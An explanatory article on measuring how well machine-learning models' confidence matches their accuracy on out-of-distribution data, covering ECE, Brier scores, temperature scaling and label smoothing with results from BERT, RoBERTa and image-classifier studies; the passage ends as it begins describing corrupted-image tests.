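# Uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution data: how they are tested and why calibration is usually worse there

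## What calibration is and how it is tested on unfamiliar data

Machine-learning models that classify images or answer questions can give each answer a confidence, which is an estimated probability that the answer is correct. An image classifier computes its confidence from its output scores. A language model's confidence can come from the probabilities it gives to words, or the model can write out a figure such as "80%". Calibration is how closely confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model is calibrated, answers given 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Researchers test calibration on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, and usually find that it is worse there.

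Calibration matters because people use a model's confidence to make decisions. A common rule lets a system act alone when its confidence is at least 90% and sends every other case to a person. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give two examples: a diagnosis system that passes low-confidence cases to a doctor, and a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle.

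Suppose a system with the 90% rule receives 1,000 cases and keeps 600 of them, with an average confidence of 95%. If it is calibrated, about 30 of the 600 answers are wrong, and the operator can work this out without checking any of them. If the system is then used at a new hospital and again keeps 600 cases with an average confidence of 95%, but is right on only 80% of them, it makes 120 errors instead of 30. The operator cannot detect this increase from the system's output.

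In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) chose confidence thresholds on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, so that models would have an error rate of at most 20% on the questions they answered themselves. Shen then reused the thresholds on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models in the comparison exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions itself and got about half of those wrong.

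On familiar inputs, such a problem is fairly easy to fix because engineers have labelled examples and can count the errors. On unfamiliar inputs, they usually have no labels yet, and models tend to make more mistakes, so the rule has more errors to catch. Statistical guarantees do not solve this either. *ShiftGuard* (2026) and Shen both use a labelled sample to calculate an upper limit on the error rate of accepted answers, but the limit holds only if later inputs come from the same source as the sample. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that testing uncertainty estimates matters most when the distribution changes.

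### Measuring calibration

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 of 100 answers with confidence 0.8 should be right. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident. Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show that 0.8 was the correct confidence for it.

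A model rarely produces exactly the same confidence twice, so in practice researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}(b)$ and $\text{conf}(b)$ are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Take twenty invented predictions in three bins:

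| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.20 |

The ECE is (10/20 × 0.15) + (6/20 × 0.25) + (4/20 × 0.20) = 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.04 = 0.19. Many papers would print this as 19%, or just 19. Under the 90% rule, the system would keep the ten predictions in the top row. Their confidence implies a 5% error rate, but the actual rate is 20%.

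ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that a nonzero value can mix both, as it does here. The signed gap, mean confidence minus overall accuracy, shows which is greater. Mean confidence in the table is 0.81 and accuracy is 14/20 = 0.70, so the signed gap is +0.11 and the model is overconfident on balance.

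The size of the signed gap can never exceed the ECE. The signed gap is the same weighted sum over bins without the absolute-value bars, and the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

$$\bigl|\overline{\text{conf}} - \overline{\text{acc}}\bigr| = \Bigl|\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\bigr)\Bigr| \le \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl|\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\bigr| = \text{ECE}$$

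In the example, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is 0.11, which is below the ECE of 0.19. The two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. The bound is useful for reading experiments because it gives a minimum ECE from two averages. A model with mean confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6 has an ECE of at least 0.3, however its predictions are binned. But a gap of zero does not imply a low ECE, because overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others.

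### Why a low ECE is not enough

Suppose the model behind the table instead gave all twenty answers a confidence of 70%. Since 70% of them are correct, they would fall in one bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE would be exactly zero. But the confidence would no longer help anyone decide which answers to check. The system would defer every answer at a 90% threshold and none at a 60% threshold.

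AUROC can reveal this problem. It is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another. For confidence, the two groups are usually the correct and the incorrect answers. The table has 14 correct and 6 incorrect answers, which make 84 pairs. Confidence orders 49 of them correctly, counting each tie as half, so its AUROC is 0.58. The constant 70% ties every pair and gets 0.5, which is chance. Something similar happens in real models. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly and had an ECE of only 0.068 before any correction, but its AUROC for correct against incorrect answers was 0.51.

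AUROC has the opposite blind spot. It depends only on order, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged and ruin the calibration.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with the outcome $y_i$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

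Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Ovadia and colleagues describe how it splits into three parts: uncertainty − resolution + reliability. For the twenty predictions:

- Uncertainty is what the overall accuracy alone implies, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- Resolution is the weighted squared distance of each bin's accuracy from 0.70, which comes to 0.0175. It measures how far confidence sorts better answers from worse ones.
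- Reliability is the weighted squared gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.038. This is the calibration part.

The total is 0.21 − 0.0175 + 0.038 = 0.2305, which is worse than the 0.21 scored by a constant 70%. The model's confidence carries a little information, which lowers the score by 0.0175, but its miscalibration raises the score by 0.038. Replacing each bin's confidence with the bin's accuracy would keep the information and remove the miscalibration, for a score of 0.1925.

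Brier scores are hard to compare between datasets that differ in accuracy, because the score can change even when calibration does not. A perfectly calibrated model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence scores 0.09 on a dataset where it is right 90% of the time and 0.24 on one where it is right 60% of the time. Some authors sum the squared errors over all the classes and others average them, so scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.

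### Bins and small samples

ECE depends partly on choices unrelated to the model, such as how predictions are binned. Merging the lower two rows of the table gives one bin of ten predictions with mean confidence 0.67 and accuracy 0.60. The underconfidence in one row then cancels about half of the overconfidence in the other, and the ECE drops from 0.19 to 0.11. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one recalibrated classifier had a measured error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

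Small samples have the opposite effect and tend to make ECE too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions in a bin, all at 0.8. On average eight are right, but in any one sample the count might be six or ten, and a deviation in either direction raises ECE. The expected gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 if the bin has 1,000 predictions. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) compared a range of estimators and found large errors in all of them on very small datasets. It advises against judging calibration on so little data.

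*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two biases together can reverse a conclusion. Across one family of image classifiers, more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins, because the small-sample bias is larger near 50% accuracy and shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Accuracy normally falls on the OOD dataset, so the same bins and sample size can inflate the ECE more there than on the first dataset.

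*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) recommends bins with equal numbers of predictions, because the ranking of methods then depends less on the number of bins. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a classifier fitted to estimate the relation between a model's outputs and the correct answers. Most published figures still come from binned ECE, with 10 bins in one paper, 15 in another and 100 in a third. Small differences between papers therefore mean little, but a rise from 0.02 to 0.12 on a large test set is meaningful.

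### Temperature scaling

The most common correction for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised. A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number $T$ first:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

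Suppose a model gives the classes cat, dog and fox raw scores of 3, 1 and 0. With $T = 1$, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With $T = 2$, the scores become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. With $T = 0.5$, the probability of cat is 0.98. The prediction is "cat" each time, so changing $T$ changes the confidence but not the accuracy.

Engineers choose $T$ on held-out labelled data, normally by maximising the probability that the model gives to the correct classes. By adjusting only this number, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. But the held-out data came from the same distribution as the test data, and a temperature that corrects confidence on one dataset may be wrong for another.

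Temperature scaling also cannot create information. Where confidence is a single stated percentage, Shen proves that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves the order of the answers alone, and with it the AUROC for correct against incorrect answers. (With softmax over three or more classes some pairs of inputs can change places, because confidence then depends on all the scores.)

The bound on the signed gap also limits how much temperature scaling can help. Shen's rescaling cannot bring a stated confidence that starts above 50% down to 50% or below, whatever the temperature. If a model's stated confidence is always above 50% and it is right less than half the time, its ECE therefore stays above 0.5 minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small language model, answered 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so its ECE had a floor of 0.276. The best temperature left its ECE at 0.283.

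### What can differ between two datasets

"Out of distribution" covers several different kinds of change. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$, and $P(y \mid x)$ the probability that $y$ is the correct answer for that input.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Real cases can fit this definition less neatly. Light cloud in a satellite image leaves the land below recognisable, while complete cloud may remove the evidence for any answer.

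The relation between input and answer can also change, so that $P(y \mid x)$ is different. For example, the question "Who is the prime minister?" can have a different correct answer after an election. Many authors call this concept shift. It can make a model wrong even on an input that looks familiar.

Semantic shift occurs when a model receives inputs whose true class is not among those it can choose. For example, Ovadia and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to classifiers whose ten classes were animals and vehicles. Definitions vary between authors. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for new classes, as here, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, uses it for a changed relation between input and answer.

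The distinction determines which measurements make sense. Under covariate shift, one of the available answers is still correct, so researchers can count right and wrong answers and calculate the ECE as usual. With the house numbers, every available answer is wrong, so accuracy is zero in every bin and the ECE equals the model's mean confidence. Even a model that spread its probability evenly over the ten classes, which is about the best it could do, would get an ECE of 0.1, because the largest of ten probabilities that add up to one can't be lower than that. Ovadia and colleagues instead report how confidence is distributed on such inputs. Other researchers test whether low confidence separates these inputs from familiar ones, a task known as OOD detection.

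### The standard experiment

Most tests of calibration on unfamiliar data share one design. Researchers train a model on one dataset and use held-out examples from the same source to choose its settings, including the temperature if they use one. Without changing the model or its settings again, they measure accuracy and calibration on a test set from that source and on a second dataset with the same set of possible answers, then compare the results.

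Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa on one dataset and tested them on a second, without using the second dataset's training examples. With ordinary training, calibration error was higher on the second dataset in all three of their tasks. Ovadia and colleagues distorted test images in 16 ways at five intensities each, which shows how calibration changes as the inputs move further from the training data.

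Freezing the temperature makes the test realistic. Refitting it with labels from the second dataset would measure how well a model adapts using labels that nobody has at deployment. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) kept the temperature frozen when they tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures. They fitted each temperature once, on 400 clean images, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. For the models with satellite or aerial pretraining, the ECE under moderately heavy cloud was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. They also tested deferral, which sets aside the least confident predictions. On clean images, deferring the least confident tenth raised accuracy on the rest, but the benefit shrank towards zero as the corruption grew, because many of the errors had high confidence.

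A model can do well in this experiment even if its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, because it can stay perfectly calibrated if its confidence falls to match. A deferral rule would then send more cases to people and keep the same error rate on the rest. The experiment tests whether confidence falls by less than accuracy, which would make the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) increasingly positive.

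Developers rarely report the first half of this experiment, though doing so would take little extra work. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gives calibration. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did include it. The review is meant as an illustration rather than a full survey, and some dedicated evaluations do measure calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

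They argue that the omission is mostly habit. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgement for each example, and most multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding benchmarks already supply both. They propose adding a column for these measures to results tables and leaderboards. Open-ended writing is harder to score this way, since many different texts can be acceptable and it is unclear what "correct" or "the confidence" would refer to. The omission also occurs outside language models. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers on models for satellite and aerial data and found no calibration measures.

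## BERT and RoBERTa on three pairs of language datasets

Before 2020, most work on calibration in language processing tested models on data like their training data. Desai and Durrett measured the calibration of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that led the benchmarks of the time, on text from a different source.

BERT and RoBERTa each have about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their developers pre-trained them on large collections of text by having them predict hidden words. RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT, but its developers trained it for longer and on more text. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned both models, meaning they continued the training on labelled examples of one task. They also trained two older classifiers without such pre-training: Decomposable Attention (DA), with 382,000 parameters, and the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM),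 with 4 million.

They trained every model five times from different random starts and averaged the results. They calculated ECE with ten bins. The test sets had 4,907 to 20,217 examples, enough to keep ECE's small-sample bias low.

### The tasks and datasets

In natural language inference, a model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A woman is playing a violin in the park" implies "A woman is outdoors", contradicts "The woman is asleep" and leaves open "The woman is a professional musician". The models were trained on about 549,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. The OOD test set came from MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, which uses the same three labels but has more varied text.

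Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. "How can an adult learn to swim?" and "What is the best way for a grown-up to start swimming?" (also invented) are paraphrases, but "How long does it take to learn to swim?" is a different question. The models were trained on 364,000 pairs from Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset from a question-and-answer website. The OOD test set was TwitterPPDB, which contains pairs of tweets. According to Desai and Durrett, two tweets in it count as paraphrases if they share a link. Tweets that link to the same page can say different things about it, so the two datasets may differ in what counts as a paraphrase as well as in the kind of text.

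For commonsense reasoning, a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations. After "He fills the kettle and switches it on", for example, "He takes a cup from the shelf" is more plausible than "He pours the shelf into a cup". The models were trained on about 74,000 such questions from SWAG. HellaSWAG, the OOD dataset, has the same format, but its questions were selected by adversarial filtering, a procedure for finding questions that pre-trained models get wrong, so it is deliberately harder than SWAG as well as different from it. Guessing would give 25% accuracy on either dataset.

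### Calibration error rose in every comparison

The table gives accuracy and ECE in percent. The ID columns are for SNLI, QQP and SWAG, and the OOD columns are for MNLI, TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG.

| Datasets | Model | ID ECE | OOD ECE | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI | DA | 1.02 | 8.79 | 84.63 | 57.12 |
| | ESIM | 1.33 | 12.78 | 88.32 | 60.91 |
| | BERT | 2.54 | 7.03 | 90.04 | 73.52 |
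| | RoBERTa | 1.93 | 3.62 | 91.23 | 78.79 |
| QQP, TwitterPPDB | DA | 3.37 | 9.79 | 85.85 | 83.36 |
| | ESIM | 3.65 | 8.38 | 87.75 | 84.00 |
| | BERT | 2.71 | 8.51 | 90.27 | 87.63 |
| | RoBERTa | 2.33 | 9.55 | 91.11 | 86.72 |
| SWAG, HellaSWAG | DA | 5.98 | 40.37 | 46.80 | 32.48 |
| | ESIM | 7.01 | 19.57 | 52.09 | 32.08 |
| | BERT | 2.49 | 12.62 | 79.40 | 34.48 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.76 | 11.93 | 82.45 | 41.68 |

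Expected calibration error (ECE) is higher on the OOD dataset in all twelve rows. RoBERTa's ECE roughly doubles on MNLI and rises fourfold on TwitterPPDB and almost sevenfold on HellaSWAG.

Desai and Durrett emphasise a different result, that pre-trained models are better calibrated than older ones, with an OOD error up to 3.5 times lower. That figure matches MNLI, where ESIM's error was 12.78 and RoBERTa's was 3.62. TwitterPPDB is an exception, as ESIM had the lowest error of the four models there. This comparison between models is useful for choosing between RoBERTa and ESIM, but someone who has measured RoBERTa's error on SNLI and wants to know whether it will hold on other data needs to compare the in-domain and OOD ECE columns.

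Desai and Durrett built each test set from half of a public development set and used the other half to choose settings. Their appendix reports results on the halves used for settings, where BERT's ECE was slightly lower on HellaSWAG (2.24) than on SWAG (2.51). RoBERTa answered 59% of the HellaSWAG questions correctly in the settings half, compared with 42% in the test half. Each half has about 5,000 questions, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than two points. The halves probably contain different kinds of question, and the size of the increase in ECE on HellaSWAG depends on which half is used for testing.

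### How far confidence fell

The table does not give mean confidence, but the signed gap can never exceed the ECE, so the two columns limit what it could have been. On SWAG, RoBERTa's mean confidence was within 1.76 points of its accuracy of 82.45%, so it was at least 80.69%. On HellaSWAG it was at most 41.68 + 11.93 = 53.61%. Mean confidence therefore fell by at least

$$80.69 - 53.61 = 27.08 \text{ points,}$$

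while accuracy fell by 40.77 points. RoBERTa's confidence did respond to the harder questions. If its HellaSWAG error was all overconfidence, confidence fell by between 27 and 31 points, which is about two thirds to three quarters of the fall that calibration required.

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 4.4 points from QQP to TwitterPPDB, but its ECE rose by 7.2. Lower accuracy with unchanged mean confidence can't explain this by itself. Mean confidence on QQP was at most 93.44%, and the same confidence on TwitterPPDB would have exceeded accuracy by at most 6.7 points, less than the ECE of 9.55. Either RoBERTa was more confident about tweets than about Quora questions, or it was overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on the tweets was about 96%, which implies 4 errors in 100 answers rather than the 13 it made.

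A small fall in accuracy therefore does not guarantee a small rise in calibration error. DA is a more extreme case, with accuracy falling by 14 points and ECE rising by 34 from SWAG to HellaSWAG.

### Temperature scaling

Desai and Durrett tried two remedies that need no OOD examples. For temperature scaling, they used held-out ID data to choose $T$ from values between 0.01 and 5, in steps of 0.01, then applied that $T$ to both test sets. The table shows RoBERTa's ECE with each remedy. Its last column shows the best temperature for each dataset when fitted with that dataset's own labels.

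| Test set | Ordinary training | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 | 1.16 |
| QQP (ID) | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 | 1.39 |
| SWAG (ID) | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 | 1.10 |
| MNLI (OOD) | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 | 1.25 |
| TwitterPPDB (OOD) | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 | 2.79 |
| HellaSWAG (OOD) | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 | 2.77 |

Temperature scaling brought all three ID calibration errors below 1. It also worked on MNLI, where the best temperature (1.25) is close to the one from SNLI (1.16). On HellaSWAG it reduced the error by less than a point, because SWAG's temperature of 1.10 is far below the best one for HellaSWAG, 2.77. If RoBERTa gives one ending a confidence of 95% and divides the rest equally among the other three, a temperature of 1.10 lowers the 95% to 93%, while 2.77 lowers it to 59%. The best OOD temperatures are all above 1,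 which indicates that RoBERTa's calibration errors on these datasets were mainly due to overconfidence.

Temperature scaling raised BERT's calibration error on HellaSWAG from 12.62 to 12.83. The best temperature on SWAG was 0.99, which makes every answer a little more confident, while the best temperature on HellaSWAG was 3.61.

Desai and Durrett suggest that the best temperature may be closely related to how far the data have shifted. If so, the fall in accuracy is a poor measure of the shift, because RoBERTa's best temperature is almost the same on TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG, even though its accuracy fell by 4 points on the first and 41 on the second.

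### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training itself. In ordinary training, the penalty for an example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This penalty keeps shrinking as $p$ approaches 1, so training continues to raise the model's confidence on examples that it already gets right. Label smoothing gives the correct class a target of $1-\alpha$ and divides $\alpha$ among the other $K-1$ classes:

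$$-(1-\alpha)\log p_{\text{correct}} \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq \text{correct}} \log p_k$$

Desai and Durrett used $\alpha = 0.1$, which makes the penalty lowest at 90% confidence. On a four-option question with the remaining probability split equally, the penalty rises from 0.43 at 90% confidence to 0.58 at 99%, so training no longer rewards extreme confidence.

Label smoothing reduced RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14. (The paper's text gives this as a factor of 5.8, but the figures in its table give about 5.6.) On SWAG, the ECE rose from 1.76 to 8.81, probably because label smoothing also lowers confidence on easy, familiar questions, where high confidence was justified. RoBERTa's ECE also rose on SNLI and QQP, and even on MNLI, which is OOD, it rose from 3.62 to 4.50. BERT's ECE fell on all three OOD datasets, including from 7.03 to 3.74 on MNLI, but its ID ECE rose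 to between 6 and 10.

Whether label smoothing is worthwhile depends on how often the model receives unfamiliar inputs. Compared with temperature scaling, it raises RoBERTa's calibration error by 8.05 points on SWAG and lowers it by 9.08 on HellaSWAG. Label smoothing therefore has the lower weighted average error only if more than about 47% of the questions resemble HellaSWAG, and developers rarely know that share in advance. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between ID and OOD calibration in image models.

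Desai and Durrett also applied temperature scaling to the models they had trained with label smoothing, and most of the calibration errors rose further. RoBERTa's error on SWAG rose from 8.81 to 11.40. This is odd, because their search included $T = 1$, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a temperature that gives a low error on one half of a dataset should not add 2.6 points on the other. This step does not affect the figures for label smoothing alone.

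Label smoothing can also affect accuracy. In *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, Park and Caragea (2022) report that RoBERTa's accuracy on SWAG was 79.13% with label smoothing and 82.45% without it.

### Did the results hold up?

The original experiment tested models that are small by later standards on three pairs of datasets, and its ECE figures don't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. Desai and Durrett report averages without the variation between runs. Park and Caragea reprint those averages with standard deviations but don't say where the deviations come from. They give RoBERTa an ECE of 3.62 ± 3.2 on MNLI, and with that much variation, the rise from 1.93 on SNLI could be chance.

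A repeat of the experiment makes this unlikely. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa five times using the same datasets and splits. They found an ECE of 2.21 on SNLI and 4.06 on MNLI, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.20. The error rose from 2.44 on QQP to 10.09 on TwitterPPDB, and from 1.38 on SWAG to 8.80 on HellaSWAG. It rose in every pair, as in the original experiment, though the HellaSWAG figure is three points lower than the original. The two groups used slightly different training settings.

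He and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to forgetting. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa is fairly well calibrated at its original task of predicting hidden words. With 15% of the words hidden, its ECE was between 2.7 and 7.5 on seven datasets, and it rose by only 0.4 to 3 points when half the words were hidden. Fine-tuning on QQP raised the model's confidence on everything, including encyclopaedia text unrelated to paraphrases. After three passes through the training data, its confidence on that text was almost 100%.

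To test this explanation, He and colleagues tried methods that preserve more of what the model learned in pre-training. The most effective one on TwitterPPDB kept training RoBERTa to predict hidden words while it learned to classify. It reduced the ECE from 10.09 to 1.27 on TwitterPPDB and from 8.80 to 5.23 on HellaSWAG. But He and colleagues chose the settings for this method partly with labelled OOD examples, an advantage that a developer with only ID data would not have. They also tried adapters, which leave all the pre-trained weights unchanged and train only small added layers. RoBERTa with adapters still had an ECE of 9.84 on TwitterPPDB and 11.13 on HellaSWAG. Forgetting is probably part of the cause, but keeping the pre-trained weights is not enough to prevent the overconfidence.

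### Model size and a useful control

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, repeated the SNLI and QQP experiments with smaller versions of BERT. The smallest, Tiny, has 4 million parameters. They also trained models directly on MNLI and TwitterPPDB, which helps separate the effect of unfamiliar data from the difficulty of the dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | Tiny accuracy | Tiny ECE | BERT accuracy | BERT ECE |
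|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 82.05 | 2.61 | 89.29 | 2.70 |
| MNLI | MNLI | 69.72 | 3.61 | 84.02 | 4.72 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 47.73 | 19.64 | 69.88 | 7.25 |
| QQP | QQP | 84.21 | 3.06 | 89.47 | 1.54 |
| TwitterPPDB | TwitterPPDB | 84.62 | 6.27 | 88.77 | 5.73 |
| QQP | TwitterPPDB | 85.95 | 8.89 | 87.35 | 7.59 |

On SNLI, Tiny was as well calibrated as BERT, but its calibration error on MNLI was 19.64, compared with BERT's 7.25. Testing only on familiar data would not reveal this difference. Temperature scaling reduced BERT's MNLI error to 4.06 but left Tiny's at 18.34. On TwitterPPDB, model size made little difference.

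Training on MNLI itself gives Tiny an ECE of only 3.61, so its high error on MNLI comes almost entirely from the change of dataset. But on TwitterPPDB, much of the increase in error may come from the dataset itself rather than from its being unfamiliar to the model. BERT's error rose by 6.1 points from QQP to TwitterPPDB, and a BERT trained on TwitterPPDB has an error 4.2 points above the QQP figure. This comparison is imperfect because TwitterPPDB has only about an eighth as many training examples as QQP, and a small training set can also cause overconfidence.

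Label smoothing helped the smaller models most. It reduced Tiny's calibration error on MNLI from 19.64 to 3.65 and raised its accuracy from 47.73% to 56.57%. BERT's calibration error fell from 7.25 to 4.98. As in the original study, Dan and Roth found that label smoothing did not help on in-distribution data.

Label smoothing does not always harm ID calibration. In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten passes through smaller datasets. Label smoothing slightly reduced its ECE on film reviews (4.13 to 3.75) and on classifying questions by type (2.41 to 2.06). Before smoothing, their models had higher ID calibration error than RoBERTa had on SNLI or SWAG, so lowering their confidence could reduce the error more.

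Some training methods can also reduce calibration error on OOD data without increasing it on ID data. Park and Caragea used mixup, which trains a model on blends of two examples with correspondingly blended labels. Plain mixup raised RoBERTa's ECE on MNLI from 3.62 to 16.85. Their version blends examples that are easy for the model to learn with ones that are hard to learn. Combined with label smoothing, it gave RoBERTa an ECE of 1.12 on SWAG and 1.86 on HellaSWAG, with almost no loss of accuracy.

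### Other languages and larger models

The same pattern appears when the language changes. *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reports results for XLM-R, a multilingual model, fine-tuned on natural language inference in English only. Its ECE was 7.32 in English, 13.34 on average in the other languages and 19.07 in Swahili, the worst case.

A larger model's confidence can respond less to unfamiliar data than RoBERTa's did. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, on the multiple-choice science questions of OpenBookQA. Its ECE was 11.2 on that dataset and between 13.5 and 23.4 on six others. Accuracy ranged from 73% to 85%, but accuracy plus ECE was between 96% and 98% on all seven datasets. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, these sums equal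 the model's mean confidence, which therefore hardly changed as the questions became less familiar.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training examples that the model could answer before fine-tuning. On these examples, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising. They therefore applied label smoothing only to the examples that the model seemed to know. This reduced the ECE to 2.5 on OpenBookQA and to between 2.4 and 14.8 on the other datasets. Temperature scaling left it at 9.9 on OpenBookQA and between 10.4 and 21.3 on the others. The comparison may understate how well temperature scaling works, since it usually removes much more of the ID calibration error than it did here.

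Instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, has a similar effect. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning made several open models overconfident on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Label smoothing reduced the calibration error with little loss of accuracy, but it helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 much more than the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that calibration worsened in every language tested, including languages probably absent from the tuning data.

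Newer methods build uncertainty into fine-tuning. The method in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches off parts of the small set of weights that fine-tuning adds to a model, and averages the predictions from ten such versions. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) learns a probability distribution over the added weights instead of a single value for each. It reports ECE reductions of up to 84% on models with 7 billion to 30 billion parameters. It still uses label smoothing during training, with the same $\alpha$ of 0.1 as Desai and Durrett.

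## Image classifiers on increasingly corrupted pictures

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues distorted test data by controlled amounts to measure how calibration error grows as the data become less familiar. A comparison of two datasets can show only that calibration is worse on the unfamiliar one. The researchers compared seven ways of estimating confidence and released the predictions for others to analyse.

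Their simplest test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained classifiers on ordinary digits, then tested them on digits rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with every method, but Brier scores differed widely because confidence fell much further with some methods than with others.

The larger tests used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The distortions came from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Most imitate common faults in photographs, such as Gaussian noise in low light, motion blur from a moving camera, and frost on the lens. Each type has five intensities. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on these distortions, since the test is meant to show how a classifier handles faults it has not seen.

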